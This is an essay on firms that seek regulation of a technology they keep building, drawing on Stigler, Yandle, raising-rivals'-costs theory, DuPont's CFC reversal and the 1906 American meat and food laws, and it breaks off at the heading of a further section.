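# "Too dangerous for anyone but us": firms that ask for limits on a technology they go on building

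## The argument, and why economists distrust it

A self-exempting position is a call to restrict a dangerous activity in a way that lets the caller continue it or that mainly burdens others. The caller is usually an incumbent, a firm already established in a market. Critics have accused meat packers, a telephone monopoly, a toymaker and a cigarette company of taking such positions, and they now accuse developers of artificial intelligence (AI) of doing the same.

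People are understandably suspicious when a firm warns of the dangers of a technology it sells, since it stands to gain if the law leaves it with fewer competitors. Economists have spent half a century developing that suspicion into theory, and much of the theory is sound. But a firm can profit from a rule and still be right that the public needs it, so anyone weighing such a proposal has to judge the rule's effect separately from the firm's motive.

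### The case a firm makes

In a firm's own voice, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The technology is dangerous.
2. Someone will build it whatever we do.
3. Building it safely takes money and skill.
4. We have both.
5. So the law should keep others out, or hold them to our practice.

The argument is not silly, and most people accept something close to it for nuclear reactors and vaccine factories. But its steps follow from one another less closely than they first appear to, and whether present evidence supports them is a separate question.

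The moral case for continuing to build depends on step 2, because a firm that believed only step 1 could simply stop. Yet step 2 is a prediction about competitors, and the firm's own conduct helps make it true. If four companies each keep building because the other three will, each gives the others an excuse to continue.

Step 2 is also hard to reconcile with step 5. If the law can keep others out, it is not quite true that someone will build the technology regardless, and a ban on everybody becomes an option. Otherwise, step 5 restrains only those who obey the law. A firm can reasonably answer that the law reaches some competitors, such as small ones at home, but not large ones abroad, or that it can govern how people build the technology but not whether they do. But the firm has to make that case, with evidence about which competitors the law would reach.

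Step 4 is the hardest for outsiders to check and the one the firm is worst placed to judge. Even if the first four steps are true, they are consistent with several laws besides the one the firm wants. A government could inspect every producer, including the one asking for the law, pay for testing that small firms cannot afford, or take over production itself. In step 5, keeping others out would give the firm a market, while holding them to its practice is a much more modest demand, since anyone who can pay for the same precautions may enter. But that still makes the firm's own habits the measure of safety, so if they are poor, the law sets a poor standard for everyone.

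### Three ways out of one's own rule

A firm seldom asks for a law that restricts everyone but itself. The closest equivalent is an explicit exemption or an exclusive licence, where the law specifies who may carry on. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines. The board had not admitted a new trunk line since its creation in 1938, while the established carriers kept flying. Such an arrangement is at least easy to see and to attack.

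A standard that the caller already meets is harder to object to, because it formally binds everyone, though it costs the caller almost nothing. Bruce Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, traced the device back to the London weavers of the thirteenth century, who obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to match the London dimensions. Firms can also innovate deliberately to influence what the regulator will demand. In Puller's (2006) model, such a firm weighs the harm a tighter standard does to its rivals against the risk that the regulator will respond by demanding more of the innovator too. None of this makes the standard a bad one, and the fact that one firm already meets it may be the best evidence that others could.

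The remaining way out is a size threshold or a date that exempts the firm. A size threshold is a level of revenue, output or computing power below which a rule does not apply. A date can exempt products or businesses already in the market from a test that new ones must pass, which is called grandfathering. When the United States began licensing interstate truckers in the 1930s, more than 82,000 applications had come in under the "grandfather" clause by October 1936, against fewer than 2,000 from newcomers. Stigler's figures show that the number of licensed carriers in operation then fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

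A threshold can also put a large incumbent at a disadvantage, by exempting small firms from a costly duty that the incumbent must still meet. To work out who gains from a rule, you therefore need to know which side of the threshold each firm is on, as well as what the rule says.

### Why industries ask for rules

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator is bent away from the public's interest and towards that of the regulated industry, or of some firms in it. The idea owes most to an article by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler thought that an industry generally sought and obtained its own regulation, which was "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This reversed the familiar picture of a state imposing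 rules on reluctant businesses.

Stigler's article explains why firms so rarely ask the state for cash. A subsidy attracts newcomers, who then take a share. American oil import quotas in Stigler's day cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he reckoned that the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. They took the quotas because every new refinery would have had a claim on the cash. He hypothesized more generally that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He noted that the federal insurer of bank deposits had used its power to refuse new banks to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent.

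The public puts up with such arrangements because the losses are spread over so many people. Five billion dollars divided among some 200 million Americans is $25 a head, too little for most people to take the time and trouble to learn how oil quotas work, let alone organise against them. The refiners were few and each had millions at stake. According to ProMarket (2021), the online publication of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler took this part of the reasoning from Mancur Olson, who studied why some groups manage to act together and others do not. Legislators who turn industries down make well-funded opponents and win no support from voters, who don't notice.

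Stigler's evidence on trucks comes closest to the kind of rule at issue here, because it concerned a limit with a respectable public purpose. By the early 1930s every state capped the weight of trucks. Heavy trucks damage roads, but trucks were also taking freight from the railroads. Comparing the 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were longer (so that trucks threatened the railroads less) and where more of the roads had a good surface. Concern for the roads would explain the last result, but it less easily explains the one about rail journeys. The rules in Texas and Louisiana plainly protected the railroads. They capped the load at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations and at 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one, although the number of stations a truck serves has no bearing on how much it damages the road.

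The rest of Stigler's evidence is weaker. He himself described the results of his statistical study of which occupations obtained licensing laws as not robust, and a fiftieth-anniversary appraisal in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

An industry can also influence regulators through knowledge, without buying anything. Moss and Carpenter describe two versions of this in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of a 2014 collection on capture. In Nolan McCarty's version, which concerns complexity, even an honest regulator will tend to favour the industry when it needs information that only the industry has, though the result may still be better for the public than a ban or no rule at all. In James Kwak's version, "cultural capture", regulators absorb the industry's view of the world until they sincerely believe that its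 agenda is the public's. Both apply well to new technologies, because the people who understand the hazard mostly work for the companies creating it. A firm that takes a self-exempting position offers lawmakers both the expertise and a conclusion to draw from it.

Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a White House price-monitoring body, in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and expected to teach the regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and a few were afraid that he might succeed in getting rid of them. He named his explanation "bootleggers and Baptists" after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers gained customers who could not buy alcohol legally that day. The regulators were content too, since a flat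 ban is easy to administer.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called this theory "perhaps novel but crude", and it does leave out the question that matters most to everyone else, which is whether the Baptists were right about drink. The bootleggers' profits have no bearing on that. The theory also assumes that the bootleggers and Baptists are separate groups. A firm with a self-exempting position tries to be both, which makes its moral case harder to believe but no less likely to be true.

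Later work in Stigler's tradition is less critical of regulation. The Conversable Economist blog post *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Sam Peltzman's view that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour some firms over others. American drug law requires proof that a new medicine is safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but the cost of complying led many smaller banks to leave the business.

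### What a fixed cost does

A safety rule can favor large firms even when it costs every firm the same amount. Suppose a rule costs each firm $1 million a year in testing, record-keeping and staff. This is a fixed compliance cost, meaning that it does not grow with output. A firm selling 10 million units pays 10 cents a unit, while a firm selling 100,000 units pays $10 a unit and may well leave the market. If its exit lets the large firm charge 20 cents more a unit, the large firm takes in an extra $2 million a year and, after compliance costs, is $1 million better off under the rule it lobbied for.

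The 20-cent price rise is questionable, though, because a firm with about 1 percent of sales does not usually hold the price down on its own. The figure is believable if the rule drives out a whole group of small producers, or stops the one newcomer that was about to grow. The example also assumes that customers go on buying as much as before. The large firm in this example needs a price rise of 10 cents to break even.

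Economists call the general strategy raising rivals' costs. A firm gains from a measure that costs its competitors more than it costs the firm itself. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to ruin a smaller one. The large firm loses money at once, and more than its victim does, because it sells more units at the losing price. Any reward comes later. Raising a rival's costs can pay immediately, even if the rival stays in the market, because a competitor with higher costs produces less and the price goes up. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

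In their model, one dominant firm faces many small ones. The strategy is profitable if the price at which the dominant firm can sell its present output rises by more than the firm's average cost does. Suppose a rule adds $1 to what it costs the small firms to make one more unit. Suppose also that for each extra dollar on the price, the small firms would supply 300 more units and customers would buy 100 fewer. If the dominant firm's output stays the same, the price rises by 300/(300 + 100) of a dollar, or 75 cents. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than 75 cents to its own cost per unit. If customers would instead buy 2,700 fewer units for each extra dollar, the price would rise by only 10 cents and the strategy would hardly be worthwhile.

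That model is about costs that vary with output. A flat annual bill works differently, because firms base prices on the cost of the next unit, which the bill does not change. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that raising fixed costs helps an incumbent only if it drives a rival out or keeps one from entering. When it does, it can be profitable even if the incumbent's own bill rises as much as the rival's, or more, which is not usually true of variable costs.

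An example makes their result less surprising. In a standard textbook model of competition, a market might yield $36 million a year before fixed costs to a single firm, $16 million each to two firms and $9 million each to three. If two firms are in the market and each has fixed costs of $9 million, just enough to keep a third out, each makes a profit of $7 million. A rule then raises every firm's fixed costs to $16 million, so two firms can only break even. If one leaves, the other makes $20 million ($36 million less $16 million), nearly three times its profit before the rule.

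Hviid and Olczak reason that the rival will be the one to leave, because it will realize that a firm would be foolish to push for the higher cost unless it meant to stay. They also warn officials that a firm that appears to argue against its own interest may expect fewer competitors afterwards, a warning that applies directly to self-exempting positions.

This calculation fails in ordinary conditions. Suppose the rule costs $1 for every unit made, as it would if someone had to inspect each item. The large firm now pays $10 million and the small one $100,000, but the cost per unit is the same, so the large firm has no advantage.

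If the law instead exempts any firm selling fewer than a million units, the whole $1 million falls on the large firm, and its small competitor has the advantage. According to Stigler, we can expect such exemptions because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

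The plan also fails when there is a second large firm. If two companies each sell 10 million units, both can afford the cost, and when the small firm leaves, they compete with each other for its customers. Neither can raise its price by 20 cents unless the other does the same.

### What would count as proof

Calculations like these show that an incumbent could gain from a rule, but not that it bent the rule in its favour. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and commentators constantly infer the second from the first. They set three requirements for anyone alleging capture. The first is to state what the public interest required, specifically enough that evidence could prove the account wrong. The second is to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The third is to show that the industry intended this shift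 and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Benefit alone does not prove that an industry is responsible for a rule, since the industry may gain by accident, through official error, or as a by-product of a good rule. Carpenter and Moss give the example of the American workplace standard for cotton dust. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that the large firms, having paid to comply, had stopped asking for changes, and he presumed that they valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but Carpenter and Moss point out that laws also survive through inertia, or because the American system makes any law hard to change, or because the public likes them.

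They treat a more famous piece of evidence the same way. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be attorney general, advised a railroad president "to utilize" the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, rather than try to have it abolished. The letter shows only that one well-placed lawyer thought the railroads could capture the commission, though historians have quoted it ever since as proof that they did. Another standard case looks even weaker. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, supposedly to protect existing stations. Moss and Carpenter report a study by Moss and Jonathan Decker which found that listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, and which found no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters.

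The public interest is the difficult part of the standard to measure. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested one workable approach, asking whether industry has pulled policy away from what the legislature intended when it passed the statute. This suits cases where an agency has drifted from its mandate, but it is little help when a firm is asking for the statute itself, as is usual with a self-exempting position. In that case, somebody has to argue directly about how much harm the product does and how much the rule would prevent.

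Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. Suppose a rule brings benefits worth 100 and costs 40. If industry influence wastes 30 of the remaining 60, the public is still 30 better off than without the rule. The capture is then weak, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If industry influence wastes 70, the public is 10 worse off, so the capture is strong and the rule should be repealed or replaced. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. They also think industries now put more effort into weakening rules than into building them up as barriers, which would make a firm that asks for regulation something of an exception.

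Their standard of proof is high, and they admit that it may miss some real cases of capture. It suits an accusation made after the event. A legislator considering a firm's proposal does not need to prove capture, only to find that the proposal favours the firm more than safety requires, and then redraft it.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont is a good test case because it had a clear commercial interest in a rule and was right about the danger. It made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and air conditioners and propelled the spray from aerosol cans. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone in the stratosphere, which shields the earth's surface from ultraviolet light.

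DuPont at first resisted limits on CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company helped to pay for academic research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. It also pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. Federal agencies banned CFC propellants in aerosol cans in 1978, according to *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). European governments rejected that approach, and American producers lost an estimated fifth of the world market. When the EPA proposed further limits in 1980, DuPont helped to organise an industry alliance against them. Estimates of the damage to the ozone layer then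 fell, political interest faded, and the company stopped funding its research on substitutes.

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 reopened the question. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began studying how rising production would affect ozone, and they found significant loss under almost every scenario they tried. Management accepted their advice that output should not grow further. That September the company announced its support for international limits.

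DuPont also had money at stake. The two main CFCs were barely profitable by then. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and they were hard enough to make that only a few large companies could compete. But nobody would pay that price while cheap CFCs remained on sale. Only governments could create the market, and they had to do it internationally, since DuPont had seen from the American aerosol ban what happened when one country acted alone. Some observers suspected that expiring patents also played a part, which company officials denied.

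In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving production of certain CFCs from the 1986 level by 1998. DuPont backed the treaty, partly to head off stricter American rules, but still maintained that the science did not justify immediate cuts. The company told Congress that year that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, Greenpeace's hostile account of the company.

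DuPont's final reversal took less than a month. After senators reminded the company of its old pledge, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told them in early March 1988 that it did not intend to halt production. In mid-March an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont called for a total phase-out of a product that earned it $600 million a year, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported.

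A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. That may be so, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had settled its direction in 1986, and that the vice-president for external affairs wanted DuPont to announce first and get the credit. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* described DuPont as the leader in developing substitutes, with foreign companies close behind in the competition for a market worth $2.7 billion a year. INSEAD's business-school case *DuPont's Choice* (2026) criticizes the company's conduct up to that point as "tergiversation".

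DuPont stressed the uncertainty of the science while its business was CFCs. When its business shifted to substitutes, it stressed the danger of delay, and in 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the timetable. The company's interest explains very well when it spoke and what it emphasised, but not the ozone measurements, which came from British scientists in Antarctica and from US-led research flights. The 1988 panel had only one member from industry, DuPont's McFarland, so legislators did not have to take the company's word for anything important.

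By Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, intent and action are easy to show, but a shift away from the public interest is not, because the treaty moved policy towards protecting the ozone layer. The rule also bound DuPont, which had to give up its own product. Its position comes closest to that of a firm asking for a standard it is better placed than others to meet. DuPont did gain an advantage over small producers, especially in developing countries. They were the main losers, because they could not make the substitutes and governments refused to require the large companies to license the technology. One could call that weak capture, and perhaps also the slower timetable that DuPont preferred in 1987.

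DuPont also could not control the move away from CFCs that it had helped to start. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and limited the use of HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to the ozone layer. DuPont had hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand with HCFCs. Electronics manufacturers, among its most profitable customers, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, rather than wait for a new solvent.

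The ozone layer is recovering. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If present policies continue, the WMO expects ozone to return to 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Those dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the next is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

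The substitutes DuPont was developing included HFCs, which contain no chlorine and spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments have since amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs as well. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified the amendment, which the WMO expects to prevent up to half a degree Celsius of warming by the end of the century.

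## Meat and ketchup: the American food laws of 1906

In the American meat trade, small firms were among the first to call a rival's product dangerous. Until the 1870s, butchers in eastern cities bought live cattle shipped by rail from the West and slaughtered them locally. Then a few Chicago companies, chiefly Armour, Swift and Morris, began slaughtering on a huge scale and sending the carcasses east in refrigerated rail cars. Their beef was cheaper, and by the 1880s it sold about as well in New York and Boston as local beef. Critics called these companies the Beef Trust, although they never formed a legal trust and produced as much pork as beef.

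The butchers responded with a health scare. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024), a history hostile to regulation, reports that their national association condemned "diseased, tainted, or otherwise unwholesome meat" from Chicago. In 1889 local butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require inspection of the live animal, a rule that sellers of meat shipped by rail as carcasses could hardly meet. An eastern trade paper attacked Chicago beef over pleuropneumonia, a contagious lung disease of cattle, and ignored the same disease in the eastern states. Dairy farmers ran a similar campaign against margarine, which was cheaper than butter, and in 1886 Congress taxed it at two cents a pound.

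### Inspection for export

Italy restricted American pork in 1879, France in 1881 and Germany in 1883. They cited hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease people catch from worms in undercooked pork, but they also had farmers to protect. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million the next year.

The packers did not at first want much help from Washington. According to Olmstead and Rhode's *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States* (2019), when Congress debated a federal bureau to control animal diseases in 1884, Chicago's packers and stockyards led the campaign to "Kill the Bill" and dismissed contagion among livestock as a myth. A lobbyist for the packers instead proposed a voluntary inspection scheme for exports, at their own expense. Congress created the Bureau of Animal Industry anyway. According to Newman, the packers had feared that accepting federal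 inspection would look like admitting their meat was bad, but they accepted it once they saw that a government stamp could advertise their meat and that the taxpayer might pay for it.

The packers also bargained over the details of inspection. A Senate proposal of 1890 would have put the inspectors at the ports and required salted pork to sit in salt for sixty days. Armour's lobbyist got the inspections moved to Chicago, and got salted meat inspected only if it was going to a country that demanded inspection. The resulting law was too weak for Germany, so in March 1891 Congress passed a stronger one. Inspectors now had to examine export animals before and after slaughter, and they could also inspect meat bound for other states. Six European governments, including Germany's, lifted their bans on American pork in 1891 and 1892. By 1900 meat exports had recovered to $114 million.

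Economists disagree about why Congress passed the 1891 law. Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, links it to the previous year's Sherman Antitrust Act and attributes both laws to complaints from local slaughterhouses and from farmers who sold cattle to the packers. On this account, it was the packers' rivals who sought protection. Libecap also argues that there was no serious threat to health at home. Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"*, reply that in December 1890 a House committee listed six diseases and parasites dangerous to people, and that the national veterinary association had been calling for rigorous inspection for years. They accept that lost exports were the immediate reason for the law.

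Inspection turned out to cost the packers money. When an inspector condemned a diseased animal, the packer bore the loss, while uninspected competitors went on selling whatever they had. Newman, who generally defends the quality of Chicago meat, says the packers responded by secretly selling condemned meat to Americans. Congress set penalties for the practice in 1895.

By 1904 federal inspectors covered 84 percent of the beef that the four biggest packers killed in Chicago, but few of the smaller packing houses. The large firms complained that dealers were sending condemned livestock to plants with no inspector. They had a commercial reason to complain, but the uninspected plants also left a real gap in the public's protection.

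### The bargain of 1906

Upton Sinclair, a young socialist, spent seven weeks in the Chicago stockyards in 1904. The novel he based on it, *The Jungle*, appeared early in 1906. Sinclair wanted to arouse sympathy for the workers, but readers were more struck by the passages about diseased cattle and poisoned rats in the meat. By one estimate more than a million people had read the book by the end of the year, and meat sales fell.

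It is hard to establish how much of Sinclair's account was true. Investigators from the Department of Agriculture accused him of deliberate misrepresentation and found no case of poisoned rats going into food, but they were also defending their own department's inspectors. President Theodore Roosevelt wanted a second opinion and sent Charles Neill, the commissioner of labor, and James Reynolds, a lawyer and former settlement worker. They described rotten wooden tables, bloody aprons and workers spitting on floors where meat lay. Neither man knew the meat trade, and the historian Gabriel Kolko argues in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that they often mistook the ordinary horrors of slaughter for bad hygiene, which may explain their reaction to the blood but not the spitting they reported.

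Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana introduced a meat inspection bill in May, and the Senate passed it within days. The packers then lobbied the House of Representatives, where James Wadsworth, a wealthy rancher, chaired the agriculture committee. Roosevelt threatened to publish the Neill-Reynolds report if the House weakened the bill, and he published it on 4 June. The final law was a compromise.

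| Provision | Large packers' position | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of all meat crossing state lines | For | Included |
| Federal sanitary standards for plants | For, if "reasonable" | Included |
| Packers to pay for inspection | Against | Taxpayers pay ($3 million) |
| Dates on canned meat | Against | Left out |
| Appeal to the courts against inspectors | For | Left out |

Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co., who spoke for the Chicago packers at the House hearings, said that the government could put in as many inspectors as it liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". Beveridge answered that an industry that gained so much from inspection ought to pay for it. The packers also objected to dates on cans because, they said, shoppers would pass over older cans that were still good. Beveridge gave way on both provisions because the House would not yield, and for several years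 afterwards he tried without success to restore them.

Court review mattered most to the law's effectiveness. Under Beveridge's bill, a packer could appeal an inspector's decision to the inspector's superior and then to the head of the bureau, whose decision was final. Legal History Blog's *Newman on Progressive-Era Meat Inspection* (2018) quotes the packers' lawyer, who objected that this was "the Government deciding its own case". At his request, Wadsworth's committee added a right of appeal to the federal courts. Dissenting members warned that judges would have to retry the facts every time an inspector found a dirty plant. Roosevelt also opposed the clause, and it was dropped. The reformers also secured civil service examinations for the inspectors, so that politicians friendly to the packers could not hand out the jobs.

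The Act applied only to interstate and foreign trade, so it did not cover slaughterers who sold within one state. Kolko notes that even in 1944 federal law covered only 68 percent of American meat. A later amendment, reproduced by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018), also exempts animals that farmers slaughter on their own farms and retail butchers supplying their customers. Federal inspection therefore largely left out the corner butchers who had attacked Chicago beef in the 1880s. It most burdened mid-sized companies that shipped to other states and had previously escaped inspection.

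### Did the big packers want it?

Historians usually described the meat inspection law as a defeat for the Beef Trust until Kolko argued that the big packers were "warm friends of regulation, especially when it primarily affected their innumerable small competitors". The six largest packers slaughtered less than half of the nation's cattle, the number of competitors was growing, and agreements to control the market kept collapsing. Inspection offered the big packers a government seal for the meat they sold in Europe, while placing a burden on smaller firms at home.

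Good evidence supports part of this. In March 1906, two months before Beveridge introduced the bill, J. Ogden Armour wrote in the Saturday Evening Post that evading inspection would be commercial suicide, and that no big packer should take uninspected meat from a small one. Wilson told the House committee that uninspected firms had "a tremendous advantage" because they lost nothing to condemnations. George Perkins predicted in a letter to J. P. Morgan that the law would give the packers a government certificate for their goods worldwide.

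Kolko's most quoted scene is less convincing. In August 1906 the secretary of agriculture promised a gathering of packers the most severe inspection on earth, and the minutes record "loud applause". By then the packers had won on fees and dates, and they badly needed customers to trust them again. Their applause therefore does not show whether they would have asked for the law without the scandal.

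Newman shares Kolko's suspicion of the law but thinks Kolko got the sequence of events wrong. The Chicago packers rewrote a bill that would have charged them for inspection, but they did not start the campaign of 1906. Newman found no time when they lobbied for a government-enforced cartel. They had also resisted the animal disease bureau in 1884, which counts against Kolko's broader claim that the large packers led the movement for federal inspection from the beginning. Most likely, the packers wanted inspection that was free to them and compulsory for their competitors, and Sinclair's novel made Congress willing to pass some kind of law.

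In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this looks like weak capture. The packers changed the bill to suit themselves, but the public still got inspectors in plants that had never had any, and the packers lost the clause that could have crippled inspection.

### Sick cattle and small packers

From 1906 to 1916, by Olmstead and Rhode's count, inspectors held back 1,256,000 cattle for tuberculosis, 1.8 percent of the number slaughtered. They let most of these through after cutting away the infected parts, but condemned 288,000 carcasses. They also sent more than 500,000 hogs to the rendering tanks for tuberculosis.

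It is harder to say how many people this saved. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that bovine tuberculosis killed at least 15,000 Americans a year around 1917, though people caught it mainly from milk. Newman objects that thorough cooking kills the germs and that few Americans ate raw meat. He also cites a commission of doctors and veterinarians that thought several condemnation rules could be relaxed without endangering consumers. These are fair points about how strict the inspectors needed to be, but cooking did not protect the people who handled the carcasses, and shoppers could not tell which meat came from sick animals.

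Writers on both sides are far more confident about what happened to competitors than the evidence justifies. Newman says the number of interstate packers dropped from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Kolko says the number of companies in the field rose by 52 percent between 1899 and 1909. Both could be right, since seven of Kolko's ten years came before the Act, and a firm that gave up interstate trade could carry on within its own state. But Legal History Blog reports inspectors at 913 plants in 1926. Either the interstate trade recovered or these figures count different things, so the drop to 300 is weak evidence of the Act's effect.

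The large packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 percent in 1908 to 69 percent in 1919, then fell to 58 percent by 1929. The First World War brought enormous foreign orders during this period. Armour's profits rose from 6 percent of net worth in 1906 to over 9 percent in 1910, but *The Jungle* came out in 1906, so starting from that year makes the rise look larger. In 1910 the industry estimated that the law had raised the price of meat by three to five cents a pound, or about a quarter. Consumers were angry about meat prices at the time, and packers had good reason to blame the government.

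The law might have hurt small firms in two ways, though it is less clear how many it hurt. The sanitary rules brought fixed compliance costs, such as separate machinery for certain products and sometimes a rebuilt plant. Chicago's newer buildings needed fewer changes. Small packers also complained that inspectors condemned cheap meat they had buyers for.

Free inspection also forced the Department of Agriculture to choose where to send its inspectors, because Congress voted a fixed sum to pay for them. A trade journal complained in 1906 that when a plant looked too small to justify an inspector, the department told the owner to stop selling across state lines. Decades later, Senator Millard Tydings described would-be packers in Maryland who had brought their plants up to standard but still could not ship, because there was no money to inspect them. About 600 inspectors were then working in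 the plants of the four biggest companies. The Maryland packers got inspectors three months after Tydings took up their case.

A fee for each animal would have given the large packers no such advantage and might have paid for inspectors wherever they were needed. The packers fought the fee to save money, but by defeating it they also got a system in which a shortage of government inspectors could shut out a small competitor.

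### Heinz and the preservative

Roosevelt signed the meat act and the Pure Food and Drugs Act on 30 June 1906. The second act dealt with adulterated and mislabelled products in interstate trade, and Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, was its main champion. Earlier bills had failed for years, partly because food companies wanted to use them against one another. Makers of cream-of-tartar baking powder wanted a law to handicap the cheaper alum powders, and distillers of straight whiskey wanted one that would make blended whiskey look impure.

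*The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) uses two Senate votes to study what broke the deadlock. In 1903, senators from states that made patent medicines or blended whiskey tended to vote against taking up a food and drug bill, and the strength of the women's temperance movement in a state made no clear difference. By 1906, magazines had exposed the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines. In that year's vote, the temperance movement had a clear influence, and the industries' influence was no longer clear. Other explanations are possible because the study compares only two votes, but the pattern fits the history.

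Ketchup makers disagreed over sodium benzoate, a preservative that stops mould and yeast. Most used it because ketchup tended to ferment once the bottle was opened. Many also used trimmings from tomato canning, which spoiled easily. H. J. Heinz's company in Pittsburgh learned to do without benzoate by using ripe tomatoes, more sugar and vinegar, and cleaner handling, though this cost more. Heinz backed Wiley's campaign and advertised against benzoate, in effect asking for a standard it already met.

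Heinz also had a respectable argument that benzoate, even if harmless, let manufacturers sell poor tomatoes that would otherwise have gone bad, and shoppers could not tell. But that was a complaint about quality, which a label would have addressed. To justify a ban, Wiley needed to show that benzoate made people ill.

Since 1902, Wiley had been testing whether preservatives were harmful, using volunteers whom the newspapers called the Poison Squad. Twelve young men, mostly employees of the Department of Agriculture, ate all their meals at a table run by Wiley's bureau. In each trial they ate ordinary food, then took a preservative with it, then went back to ordinary food alone. The first preservative was borax, which the cooks hid in the butter. When the men worked this out and stopped eating the butter, they were switched to capsules. The staff weighed the men and their food, analysed their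 urine and faeces, and noted any symptoms. In 1908 Wiley reported that benzoate had upset the volunteers' digestion and general health, and recommended keeping it out of food.

This was careful work for its time, and few people had tested food additives so systematically. But there was no control group eating the same meals without the preservative, so symptoms caused by a spreading cold or hot weather could be mistaken for effects of the chemical. The men also knew they were swallowing something suspect, and they took far more benzoate than anyone would get from a serving of ketchup.

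Firms that used benzoate had meanwhile complained to the White House. Roosevelt was already annoyed with Wiley for doubting the safety of saccharin, which the president took in coffee. In January 1908 Roosevelt set up a board of scientists to rule on disputed questions, under Ira Remsen, the president of Johns Hopkins University and the discoverer of saccharin. On benzoate, the board repeated the test, as Wiley's critics had asked. Three of its members ran separate feeding trials on young men, and in January 1909 the board reported that up to half a gram a day did no harm. Doses of up to four grams slightly changed some bodily processes but did not damage health.

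A person would have to eat half a kilogram of ketchup containing 0.1 percent benzoate to take in half a gram of it. The Department of Agriculture decided in March 1909 to allow benzoate if the label stated the amount. American regulations now class it as generally recognized as safe at up to 0.1 percent of a food, contrary to Wiley and Heinz's view that it was poisonous.

Law and Libecap, drawing on earlier historians, say that Wiley enforced the 1906 law in ways that favoured firms that used no preservatives. Those firms gained no lasting advantage, because Wiley resigned and his successors had no close ties to them. Heinz did come to dominate the American ketchup market with a thicker, sweeter ketchup, but its competitors remained free to use benzoate.

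Heinz and the Chicago packers both stood to profit from the rules they supported, but disease in the cattle was a much more serious problem than any harm from the ketchup. Heinz's rivals escaped a ban because they could demand a second set of experiments from scientists who did not work for Wiley. Small packers had no comparable way to challenge how the department assigned its inspectors. A fair test of tuberculous beef would not have helped them, because their difficulty was getting their meat inspected at all.

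## Are large food producers safer? Meat plants, farms and infant formula

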